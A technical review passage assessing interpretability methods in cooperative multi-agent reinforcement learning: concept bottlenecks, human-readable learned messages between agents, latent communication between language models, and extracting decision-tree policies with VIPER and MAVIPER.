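The observation loss is meant to tie the concepts to things the agent can see. The prediction loss trains a model to predict the next concepts. The team also receives a curiosity reward that grows with the model's prediction error, which encourages it to try unfamiliar situations. The weight of this reward starts at 1 and decays exponentially at a rate of $9.2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the decay is applied per environment step, the weight is still 0.63 after the 5 million steps of the longest runs, so a large drop in the reward would have to come mostly from better predictions.

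### Win rates against default baselines

Both papers use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and level-based foraging. In the first, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. In the second, agents of different skill levels must combine their levels to pick up food. Both papers repeat training with five random seeds and present most results as curves.

Ge and colleagues compare CMQ with eight methods, including VDN and QMIX. They report an average gain of nearly 20% in win rate on the hardest StarCraft maps and nearly perfect results on corridor, where six units face 24. CMQ was not the best method on 3s5z_vs_3s6z (eight units against nine). ELV won over 90% of its battles there. It also led on the other very hard maps, matched the baselines on easy ones and earned higher returns than QMIX in foraging. When ELV's agents used VDN's plain sum instead of QMIX's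 mixing network, they won often on corridor and on 6h_vs_8z (six units against eight), where ordinary VDN hardly ever won.

The ELV researchers attribute VDN's failures to its limited capacity to represent team values. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that these maps don't need anything more than careful tuning. Their median win rates were:

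| Map | QMIX, before tuning | QMIX, tuned for each map | VDN, improved common settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 43% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 87% |

Some of the changes were simple. On corridor, switching the optimiser from RMSprop to Adam raised QMIX's win rate by 100 percentage points. On 6h_vs_8z, letting random exploration fade over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, widening the network from 64 to 256 units added 18.

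*Escaping Local Views* lists Adam as the optimiser for ELV, but lists RMSprop in its section on the baselines. It also reports reducing exploration over 100,000 steps on the very hard maps, a period that Hu and colleagues found too short. CMQ and its baselines all used RMSprop, which makes the comparison fairer, but they also stayed close to the default settings. Hu and colleagues ran eight games in parallel and found that Adam helped when samples arrived quickly, so the newer experiments might not show the same gains. Still, a baseline that scores near zero on corridor is weak evidence of what black-box agents can do on that map.

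### Curiosity and communication

*Escaping Local Views* also reports ablations that removed one part of ELV at a time. Without the curiosity reward, the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z dropped sharply and the agents settled on a poor strategy. On corridor, they learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. These agents still had the concept slots, the shared context and the observation loss, so on 3s5z_vs_3s6z the parts meant to explain the policy were not enough to produce the high win rate.

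Curiosity rewards don't require concepts. *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases its reward on errors in predicting each agent's action values. Combined with a memory of successful episodes, this reward gave large gains on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and without the reward the method failed on one of the hardest maps. ELV's concepts might still be a better basis for curiosity than action values or raw observations. Testing this would require a QMIX team with a curiosity reward but no concepts, which ELV's experiments don't include.

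Removing the observation loss hurt most on 6h_vs_8z. The researchers suggest that the loss keeps concepts stable across diverse types of unit, but they describe the agents' side on this map as six identical Hydralisks. Rebuilding observations may instead help the network learn useful features, as an extra training task often does.

ELV's agents also have information that QMIX's agents lack. The published algorithm calculates the shared context $z$ from every agent's concepts before the agents act, in both training and execution. Real robots would have to send one another up to 256 numbers at each time step, or send them to a central computer that returns $z$. ELV's action selection is decentralised, as the researchers call it, only in the sense that each agent picks its own action after this exchange.

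In one experiment, the researchers varied how far each of six agents could see in a foraging task on a 10 × 10 grid. ELV earned similar returns at distances of 2, 4 and 8 cells. MA²E, which tries to infer the missing information from each agent's own observations, did much worse at 2 and 4 cells but caught up at 8. The researchers credit ELV's concept-based representation. However, short sight should matter less to any team whose members share what they see, so sharing may also explain the result.

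In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how extra information affects agents' performance on three randomised five-a-side StarCraft tasks. Letting QMIX's agents see the full state when they acted raised win rates from 61.7% to 64.8%, from 48.4% to 56.4% and from 34.8% to 40.1%. But when agents simply shared all their observations, win rates fell to between 7% and 18%, probably because there was too much redundant input to learn from.

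A better baseline for ELV would be a communicating team without named concepts. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) describes such a method, MASIA, which pools all the agents' messages into a representation meant to reflect the true state, much as ELV's context does. MASIA did worse than QMIX on all three of Bae and colleagues' tasks, so ELV might well beat it. That would make ELV a good communication method but leave open whether its concepts contribute anything beyond the messages.

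### What the evidence says about the concepts

Without labels, even "present" and "absent" are arbitrary names. Swapping the two embeddings in every slot and replacing each $p_k$ with $1 - p_k$ would leave the outputs of CMQ and ELV unchanged. Any meaning assigned to a concept therefore has to come from evidence gathered after training.

Both papers show cluster plots made with t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points and tries to keep similar lists close together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. The ELV researchers also see it as a good sign that points from different agents mix within each cluster, but some mixing is expected because the agents share the layers that produce the concepts. A plot from an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from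 the architecture.

CMQ's other evidence is a heatmap of one episode on an easy map. It shows one randomly chosen concept and each agent's contribution to the team's value. Agent 5 contributes a lot early on, probably while under attack, and its contribution becomes strongly negative when it dies. Ge and colleagues don't name the concept. They say they demonstrate how interventions affect decisions, but they report no intervention results.

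ELV's evidence is more substantial. To name the slots, the researchers measured how much each one affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as an enemy's data or the agent's own state. They then assigned each part to a different slot, choosing the matching that maximised the total effect. On 3s_vs_5z, where three units face five, this named 11 of the 16 slots. The matching would name 11 slots in an untrained network too, so the names need further support. The names also describe what the decoder reads from a slot, which may differ from what the policy uses it for.

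The researchers then fixed one slot's probability at 0 or 1 and ran ten episodes for each setting. The unmodified team won every episode. These are some of the results:

| Slot's assigned meaning | Wins out of 10, fixed at 0 | Wins out of 10, fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Own state | 0 | 6 |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Movement direction | 1 | 7 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Teammate 1 | 9 | 8 |
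| Teammate 2 | 9 | 9 |

Some of the slots clearly influence the policy, which is the best evidence of faithfulness in either paper. But with only ten episodes, 6 wins are not significantly different from 10, and the team won at least 6 in 16 of the 22 settings. The two teammate slots had little visible effect, which is odd for a method meant to reveal coordination, though the task may not need much coordination.

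The experiment doesn't test whether the slots' names are accurate. If a slot tracks enemy 1, switching it off should make the agents mishandle enemy 1 in particular, but the researchers recorded only wins. They followed this slot through one episode, in which its activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came back and dropped when the enemy died. This fits the name, but the slot also responded to the other four enemies, which weakens the evidence.

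ELV adds up its concepts to calculate each $Q_i(u)$, so the term $(\alpha_k + \beta_k)\,w_u^\top c_k$ is exactly what slot $k$ contributes to the value of action $u$. These terms could explain a decision more simply, without gradients or matching, by showing an operator which slots made "attack enemy 3" score higher than "retreat". The researchers don't report these contributions.

### A dependency score that ignores one of the agents

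*Escaping Local Views* also describes an episode using a score for how much one agent depends on another. At first, agent 1 depends almost equally on its two teammates, with scores of 0.502 and 0.498. Later, agent 3 chases an enemy while agent 1 supports it from a distance, and agent 1's score for agent 3 rises to 0.541. The researchers interpret this as a sign of joint tactics, but the shift is small, and the formula for the score has a more serious problem.

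The score uses the same calculation as $\beta_k$, which is supposed to capture interactions between an agent's concepts and those of its teammates:

$$\beta_k \propto \exp\Big(\sum_m q^\top W[c_k \,\|\, c_m]\Big).$$

Here $q$ comes from the shared context, and the sum runs over all $M$ of the teammates' concepts $c_m$. (A constant term makes no difference and is left out.) The matrix $W$ multiplies the two joined lists separately, so it splits into a part $W_1$ for the agent's own concept and a part $W_2$ for the teammate's:

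$$\sum_m q^\top W[c_k \,\|\, c_m] = M\,q^\top W_1 c_k + \sum_m q^\top W_2 c_m .$$

The last sum is the same for every $k$, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one, and no pairwise interaction remains. The $\beta_k$ are just a second set of attention weights on the agent's own concepts, though they could still help performance.

The dependency score is instead scaled over teammates, which cancels the term for the agent whose dependence it is supposed to measure. Agent 1's dependence on agent 3 is therefore a score for agent 3 relative to the other teammate, and all the agents rank their teammates in the same order. The original graph attention network had the same flaw. $W_2$ also has no effect on any action or loss, so training never adjusts it, and the dependency scores are computed with its random starting values. The code may differ from the printed formulas, for instance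 by applying a nonlinear function to each pair, but if it doesn't, the account of joint tactics has no basis.

### What a shorter explanation costs

The ELV researchers also trained teams with 8, 16 and 24 concepts per agent. The table shows what this means for the eight agents on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, assuming each slot keeps its 16 numbers.

| Concepts per agent | Probabilities to read per time step, whole team | Numbers in each agent's concepts | Reported effect |
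|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 128 | Sharp drop in performance on complex maps |
| 16 | 128 | 256 | Default setting |
| 24 | 192 | 384 | Little benefit on small maps, more robust on complex ones |

Teams with only eight concepts per agent perform worse on the hard maps. Having fewer concepts may not be the only cause, because the agents also share fewer numbers with one another and the network is smaller. Ge and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern with CMQ. Extra concepts helped slightly on one map and more on a harder one, but required more computation.

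The claim to go beyond the trade-off echoes the subtitle of *Concept Embedding Models*, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured both accuracy and interpretability. To compute their concept alignment score, they group examples with similar embeddings and check whether each group shares a human label. CMQ and ELV have no labels to check against. Neither paper reports a fidelity score like those for the attention penalty or tests whether the concepts help people predict or correct the agents. The number of concepts is the only measure of explanation that either paper varies, and on ELV's hard maps the shortest explanation came with the worst performance.

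## Messages between agents trained to be readable

ELV's agents share vectors, and nobody knows what the numbers represent until someone investigates after training. Most methods for learned communication have this problem. Each agent's network produces a message, its teammates' networks take the message as input, and training adjusts the sending and receiving networks to raise the team's return. The return would stay the same if the sender and receivers all swapped the meanings of two signals, so the reward does not favor a code that people know.

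*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) describes agents that formed a structured language without exposure to a human one. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an earlier attempt to make such codes more like English. One agent had to tell another which picture was the target, and it was also trained to label pictures with their usual names. Many of its symbols came to match those names.

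Later methods express the same idea as a sum of losses,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{read}},$$

which is the regularised objective with its signs reversed. The second term can measure how far a message is from what a person would write, or how badly a listener could reconstruct what the sender saw.

### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, gave the second version a formal statement. A speaker receives an input $x$ and sends a message $c$, and a listener then takes an action $y$. Training maximises

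$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m_x \,\|\, \hat m_c)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(x;c).$$

Utility $U$ is the task reward. In the middle term, $m_x$ is the speaker's belief about what it saw, and $\hat m_c$ is a decoder's reconstruction of that belief from the message alone. The term is small when the message is informative. Complexity, $I(x;c)$, is the mutual information between input and message, roughly the number of bits the speaker uses. The best policy is to stay silent if complexity is the only term. Agents trained only on utility develop a code for one task, while those trained only on informativeness describe everything.

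In one test, the speaker saw a target location and sent a single message to the listener, which had to travel to the target. Raising $\lambda_I$ with no penalty on complexity sped up learning and increased the reward. But the speaker's input was the target's location, so a message that let the decoder reconstruct that input contained exactly what the listener needed. An agent that sees many irrelevant things would have to use part of its message to describe them. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin et al. (2021) trained agents to send messages from which their observations could be reconstructed, and acknowledged that this may work less well when agents need to be selective.

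Tucker and colleagues also had agents name colours and compared the results with naming systems from 110 human languages. On a scale where lower means more alike, agents trained on all three terms scored 0.16 and agents trained on utility alone scored 0.42. The three-part objective made the agents group colours much as people do, but it did not teach them human words. The decoder learns the code together with the speaker, so a person would still need a list of what each signal means.

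People may find some codes easier to learn than others, even when the codes don't use English. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that human partners learned a code faster and better when its symbols came from a structured space than when they were arbitrary.

### Borrowing sentences from GPT-4

*Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) tied the code to English. Its method, LangGround, starts with a team of GPT-4 agents that play the task through a text interface and write messages to one another. The researchers told the GPT-4 agents the rules but not how to coordinate. This produced between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per task, each containing an observation, an action and the accompanying message. An embedding model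 then converted each message into 256 numbers.

The reinforcement-learning agents never write sentences. Each sends a vector of 256 numbers, and every agent acts on the average of the team's vectors. Whenever agent $i$'s observation $o$ and action $a$ match an example from the GPT-4 games, training compares its vector $c$ with the embedding $D(o,a)$ of the GPT-4 message:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t,i}\big[1 - \cos\big(c_t^i,\, D(o_t^i, a_t^i)\big)\big].$$

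The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An operator reads a message by looking up the GPT-4 sentence whose embedding is closest to it.

Li and colleagues used two kinds of task. In predator–prey, three agents have 20 steps to reach a stationary prey on a 5 × 5 grid. With vision 1 they see nearby cells, and with vision 0 they see the prey only when they are in its cell. In the bomb task, three agents search five rooms for five bombs. Each agent carries two of the three colours of wire cutter, and some bombs need several colours in the right order. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 for predator–prey and 10 for the bomb task.

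### Does the language term slow the team down?

Li and colleagues' curves, from three training runs, show LangGround finishing about as fast as the best baselines in predator–prey and faster than all the baselines in the bomb task. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives average step counts (fewer is better) for most of the same methods and for its own, GLC.

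| Method | Prey, vision 1 | Prey, vision 0 | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| IC3Net (similar design, no language term) | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| aeComm (Lin et al.'s method) | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB (Tucker and colleagues' method) | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No communication | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| GLC | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |

The comparison with IC3Net suggests that the language term does not reduce task performance and can improve it a great deal. However, aeComm did almost exactly as well as LangGround on all three tasks, even though its messages are unreadable. IC3Net probably did worse because it had no extra signal tying messages to observations, and English is only one way to provide that signal.

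The GPT-4 sentences also contain useful information about how to play. For example, "Moving down from (0, 3)" gives both a position and a move, so an agent has to represent both to match it. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the sentences having come from competent players. The tag game has the same confound, since only the concept policies had expert labels and they were compared with a plain policy.

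### What the readability scores leave out

Li and colleagues scored readability without human readers. Cosine similarity to the GPT-4 reference was 0.79 to 0.82 above chance. They also compared the looked-up sentence with the reference using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.42 to 0.52.

Neither score measures whether the important word is right. In one experiment, the researchers kept the prey out of four locations during training, then placed it in those locations afterwards. When the prey was at (1,1), one agent's message was translated as moving towards prey at (1,0). The average cosine similarity for (1,1) was 0.81, about the same as for the other three locations, where the example translations gave the correct coordinates.

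The vectors can also carry private information. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so an agent could send a longer vector for "urgent" and a shorter one for "not urgent" without changing the translation or the loss. At a similarity of 0.82, about a third of the vector's squared length also comes from a component at right angles to the reference sentence's vector. Teammates receive the whole vector, but the operator sees only the nearest sentence. This is the same problem as leakage in a concept layer.

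A direct test would replace each vector with the exact embedding of its translation while the team is playing. If the team did just as well, the translations would contain everything the receivers needed. Neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report this test.

### Playing with a stranger

The best practical reason for a shared language is that agents may have to work with partners they did not train with. Li and colleagues teamed two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent, translated messages in both directions, and ran 24 episodes per condition. Du and colleagues did the same with GLC. The table gives the average number of steps.

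| Trained agents | Prey, vision 1 | Prey, vision 0 | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| GLC | 7.9 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| aeComm | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The comparison with aeComm matters most, because aeComm agents are also trained to coordinate but don't share a language with GPT-4. LangGround was 2.0 steps faster than aeComm with vision 0, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.7 steps slower to 4.7 faster. In the bomb task it was 2.9 steps slower, and that interval also includes zero. So the experiment is too small to show that the shared language helped. GLC's lead over aeComm with vision 0 is clearer, at 3.3 steps (interval 0.9 to 5.7), but GLC agents were also about two steps faster when playing among themselves.

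Du and colleagues' figures should be read with some caution. The paper reports an average of 20.21 steps for the silent agents, but episodes stop at 20 steps. Its LangGround results for mixed teams match Li and colleagues' almost exactly, including the standard deviations, so these results may not come from new runs.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers mixed agents from separately trained teams of four and ran 25,000 episodes for each mixture. Agents with private codes did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed. Agents trained with the researchers' method, LAMARL, declined only moderately and had the highest success rate in every mixture. All of these partners had learned the same small language, so the result doesn't show how the agents would cope with a person's own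 phrasing. *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with an encoder trained on varied messages from language models. Its agents could interpret phrasings they had not seen before.

### Smaller messages and better play

GLC compresses each message to 32 bits, whereas a LangGround message consists of 256 numbers and takes 8,192 bits. GLC keeps LangGround's GPT-4 alignment term and adds two more. One rewards messages from which the agent's encoded observation can be rebuilt, and the other rewards teammates for sending similar messages at around the same time.

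With vision 1, a LangGround agent sends about 43,400 bits per episode, 300 times as many as the 144 bits a GLC agent sends. GLC's shorter messages account for a factor of 256, and its faster play for a factor of only 1.2. Readability explains little of the difference, since aeComm's messages are unreadable and even shorter, at 24 bits each.

Du and colleagues also found that gradually increasing the weight on reconstruction cut the total number of bits sent with vision 0 from 308 to 279. They interpret this as a more compressed code, but both versions send 32 bits per step, and the total fell only because the agents finished in 8.7 steps instead of 9.6. BLEU was 0.62 instead of 0.65, a difference smaller than the reported spread.

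With vision 0, removing the language term lowered BLEU from 0.65 to 0.04 and lengthened the average episode from 9.1 steps to 10.9, so the readable version also played better. Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 7.6, 8.7 and 9.6 steps for GLC on this task, all at least 1.2 steps faster than the team without the language term. Among language weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, play was fastest at 0.5 in both predator–prey tasks and at 1 in the bomb task. Du and colleagues don't report readability at each weight, so the sweep doesn't show how much speed the team would lose for clearer messages. Their bomb results also vary between experiments, from 14.9 to 20.9 steps, a range that includes every communicating baseline.

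LAMARL's agents send messages in words. A program written by the researchers describes each observation, including details such as the direction of visible prey, and the agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions while MAPPO trains their actions. Over seven training runs on each of five tasks, LAMARL outperformed three methods with learned vector messages, but those methods could send only two or four numbers per message. One was a version of LangGround with its messages cut from 256 numbers to four, which may explain why it did no better than agents that sent no messages on one task.

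Toquebiau and colleagues also ran a control missing from the concept and LangGround experiments, in which some agents learned to describe their observations but never sent the descriptions. These agents still did better than silent agents with no language training, so part of the benefit comes from the labels and would remain if nobody could read the messages. Another group sent perfect descriptions written by the program but had no language training, and did worse than a group that had both. Agents that sent their raw observations did worse than every group that communicated in words, even though their messages contained more information.

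### Did the message cause the action?

A readable message may not influence the agent that receives it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) use an older distinction between positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender knows, and positive listening, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Cosine similarity and BLEU can show only positive signalling, so testing for positive listening requires an experimenter to change the message and observe how the receiver responds.

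Toquebiau and colleagues tested how agents trained with LAMARL respond to messages. They put the agents in an empty grid and inserted messages about prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already favoured moving left. This is direct evidence that the agents respond to the words as a person would expect, but it comes from one team and four messages.

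The most thorough tests of this kind use language models that exchange internal vectors. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, feeds one model's hidden states into another through a small trained adapter. A vector can carry three to four orders of magnitude more information than a word, according to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026). The survey also notes that people can't read these vectors and describes a common compromise in which agents use vectors among themselves and text where a person has to check the result.

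Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, examined whether receivers use this extra capacity. In the main system they studied, LatentMAS, copies of the same model pass on their key–value cache, the stored results of reading and thinking about a problem. The researchers replaced this cache with one from a different problem. When only the sender knew the relevant facts, one model answered every question correctly with the right cache and about 11% of them with the wrong one. On standard maths and science questions, which the receiver could solve alone, the swap made almost no difference. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points but substituting one from another question lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a cache of some kind but hardly used its content.

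LatentMAS's developers report an average gain of 2.8% when agents exchange vectors instead of text. On the tasks and models that Cheng and colleagues audited, the reported differences ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.3. The agents in these comparisons were copies of a released model, so the figures don't show how much text would reduce the performance of a team that trained together.

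In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) come closer, because they trained the channel between two models while leaving the models unchanged. Each model received one of the two facts needed to answer a science question.

| Message to the answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Correct, four exchanges | 80.8% |
| From another question, four exchanges | 46.8% |
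| Correct, one late exchange | 87.8% |

The wrong message did much more harm than no message, so the receiver was clearly using the content. The late exchange was more accurate and took three passes through the model instead of nine. But Gazzaev and colleagues leave a matched comparison with text to future work, so it is still unknown whether these agents would do worse if they had to write sentences.

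### What a shared language leaves unsaid

A human language can also be too coarse for the task. Tucker et al. (2022), in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, paired simulated English speakers with trained listeners. Listeners with more complex codes did better, but only until their codes were as complex as the English. Beyond that point, the listeners could draw distinctions the speakers never made.

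LAMARL's language has a similar limit. It has five words for position, which combine into nine regions such as "north east". If the regions are equal in size, each covers 36 cells of an 18 × 18 grid. That is precise enough to bring hunters to the right area, and the short messages are easy to learn. Another task, in which two agents had to find and occupy landmarks of the same colour, requires more precise information. LAMARL learned slowly at first in this task, and the simplest private code nearly caught up with it. LangGround's vectors can be as precise as the task requires, but an operator sees only sentences that GPT-4 has already written, which limits how precise the translations can be.

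## Replacing neural policies with decision trees

A readable message or a named concept shows part of what goes into a decision, but a neural network still chooses the action. A decision tree replaces the network with yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one number in the agent's observation with a threshold. The designer usually caps the tree's depth, the largest number of tests before an action, instead of adding a penalty. If the team plays badly, the designer can only allow a deeper tree or look for a better one of the same depth.

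Here is a hypothetical tree of depth two for a robot that has to reach a target:

| First test: is the target more than 0.1 to the right? | Second test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More than 0.5 above? Yes | Up |
| Yes | More than 0.5 above? No | Right |
| No | More than 0.1 to the left? Yes | Left |
| No | More than 0.1 to the left? No | Stay |

A reader can work out what this robot will do and what is wrong with it. It never moves down, so it can't reach a target below it. It also ignores other robots, because its three tests leave no room for them. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d - 1$ tests, so 3 at depth two, 15 at depth four and 63 at depth six.

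### Copying a neural expert

Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no test directly. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed for single agents, gets around this by training a neural policy first and fitting a tree to its behaviour:

1. Run the neural policy, called the expert, and record what it observes and does.
2. Fit a tree to these examples with a standard algorithm.
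3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead to situations that the expert never visited, so label those with the action the expert would have taken and add them to the examples.
4. Fit a new tree, repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER gives some examples more weight than others, because agreement with the expert is a poor guide to return. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor with a large reward near one end and a slightly smaller one at the other. A policy that copies the expert everywhere except at the turn towards the large reward earns nothing, while one that walks the opposite way disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the expert. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report a real case from a lunar landing game, where a tree agreed with the neural policy in 78% of states but earned 46% of its return. A simpler formula agreed in only 73%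 of states but earned almost twice the neural policy's return.

VIPER therefore weights each state by how much a wrong action could cost there:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first. If the expected return is 10 after the expert's own action and 9 after the worst one, the state has a weight of 1. If the expected return after the worst action is 0, the weight is 10, and VIPER samples the state ten times as often when it fits the next tree.

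With this weighting, a tree needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) to get a perfect score at Atari Pong, compared with 7,967 without it. A tree for balancing a pole needed only 3 nodes, but one for controlling a simulated running robot needed 9,757. People can't take in the larger trees, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could check. In a toy version of Pong, the checker found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball. The researchers looked at the faulty branch, added one test at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

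*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. So a shallow tree may do badly partly because the algorithm missed a better tree of the same depth, and not only because of the depth limit.

### From one agent to a team

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended the method to teams in two ways. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, runs VIPER once for each agent while all the others keep their neural policies. Its weights assume that the teammates act as experts:

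$$w_i(x) = V_i^*(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(x, a_i, a_{-i}^*),$$

where $x$ contains every agent's observation and $a_{-i}^*$ is what the other experts would do.

Suppose two robots are about to meet in a corridor. Both experts would slow down, but only one needs to, and a collision reduces the reward by 8. When IVIPER trains the first robot's tree, it assumes the second robot will slow down, so a mistake by the first robot doesn't reduce the reward and the situation gets a weight of zero. The same happens when it trains the second robot's tree. Neither tree learns from this situation, so the robots may collide once both use trees.

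The second algorithm, MAVIPER, trains the trees together. It collects data by running all the current trees at once, so each tree's training data includes situations caused by its teammates' real mistakes. It also averages the weight over all the actions the teammates might take. If each robot can only slow down or carry on, the corridor situation now has a weight of 4, because slowing down matters in half the cases.

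MAVIPER also grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before it adds a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation. It then drops the situations in which too few of the trees would match the expert. In the experiments, all but one had to match. A correct choice by one agent helps little if its teammates will fail anyway, so dropping these situations leaves each tree's few tests for those the team can handle.

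### One tree among experts

Milani and colleagues measure the result in two ways. Let $U_Z$ be the performance of team $Z$, $\pi^*$ the neural policies and $\hat\pi$ the trees. The individual performance ratio replaces one agent, and the joint performance ratio replaces the whole team:

$$\text{individual} = \frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})}{U_Z(\pi^*)}, \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_Z, \pi^*_{-Z})}{U_Z(\pi^*)}.$$

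A ratio of 1 means no task performance was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 because it compares performance, not agreement with the expert.

They tested both algorithms on three tasks in which agents move around a small two-dimensional world for 25 time steps. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one, which only the defenders can identify. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator–prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The trees had a maximum depth of two, four or six. The researchers fitted them ten times with different random seeds and ran 100 episodes for each. All ten fits copied the same trained expert, so the error bars don't show how much the results depend on that expert.

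Replacing one neural expert with a MAVIPER tree of depth six kept the individual ratio above 0.75 in all three tasks. The claim in the paper's conclusion is slightly more cautious, at 75% in most settings and over 90% in some. At depth two, only MAVIPER produced a predator that performed close to the expert.

A ratio of 0.75 can overstate how much a tree has learned. In physical deception, the neural adversary succeeded in 62% of episodes against neural defenders. An adversary that picked one of the two targets at random and reached it would succeed in 50%, a ratio of 0.81. None of the tree adversaries exceeded 50% against any defenders, so they may have learned to reach a target without learning to identify the real one.

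### A whole team of trees

The losses are larger when every member of a team switches. The paper's appendix gives results for trees of depth four against neural opponents:

| Team that switches to trees | Neural | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Predators: touches per episode (more is better) | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
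| Prey: touches per episode (fewer is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |

MAVIPER's joint ratio is 0.84 for defenders but only 0.54 for predators, while IVIPER's ratios are 0.36 and 0.35. The result for prey is much better, perhaps because running away takes little teamwork. In cooperative navigation, the methods performed about equally when only one agent switched to a tree, so testing one agent would have missed MAVIPER's clear lead at every tree depth when all three switched.

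To find the cause, Milani and colleagues measured which features the tests in the defenders' trees relied on. With MAVIPER, the first defender relied mostly on features of one target and the second on features of the other. With IVIPER, both relied mostly on features of the real target. A tree that learns alone has an expert teammate to cover whatever it leaves open, so it makes sense for the tree to use its few tests on the target that matters most. But when the teammate is a tree that learned the same way, neither tree covers the decoy.

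The researchers point out that watching the same target could also reveal to the adversary which one is real. The neural adversary did succeed slightly more often against IVIPER's defenders (77% of episodes) than against MAVIPER's (71%). When the researchers trained a new neural adversary to beat each team of defenders, it gained least against MAVIPER's.

### How small errors add up

Even if the agents don't duplicate one another's work, their errors accumulate. If three agents each choose correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are correct only

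$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

of the time, or about 73%. For seven agents the figure is 48%. For three agents to be correct together 90% of the time, each would have to be correct 96.5% of the time, and for seven agents 98.5%. An accuracy that looks good for one tree may be too low for a team.

The calculation assumes that the three agents' errors are independent. If the errors never coincided, all three agents would be correct only 70% of the time, and if they always coincided, 90%. MAVIPER's filter discards situations where several trees would fail, so training concentrates on the rest. The trees then tend to fail together, which is better for the team when the task requires every agent to be right. In the corridor, one careful robot is enough, so errors do the most harm when they coincide.

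Many errors do no harm because a robot that takes one wrong step can often correct it at the next, so the algorithms give more weight to states where a mistake would hurt performance more. In an ablation on physical deception, both of MAVIPER's main changes, the new weights and the predictions, improved on IVIPER. They improved the joint ratio more than the individual ratio.

### HYDRAVIPER makes the trees cheaper to train

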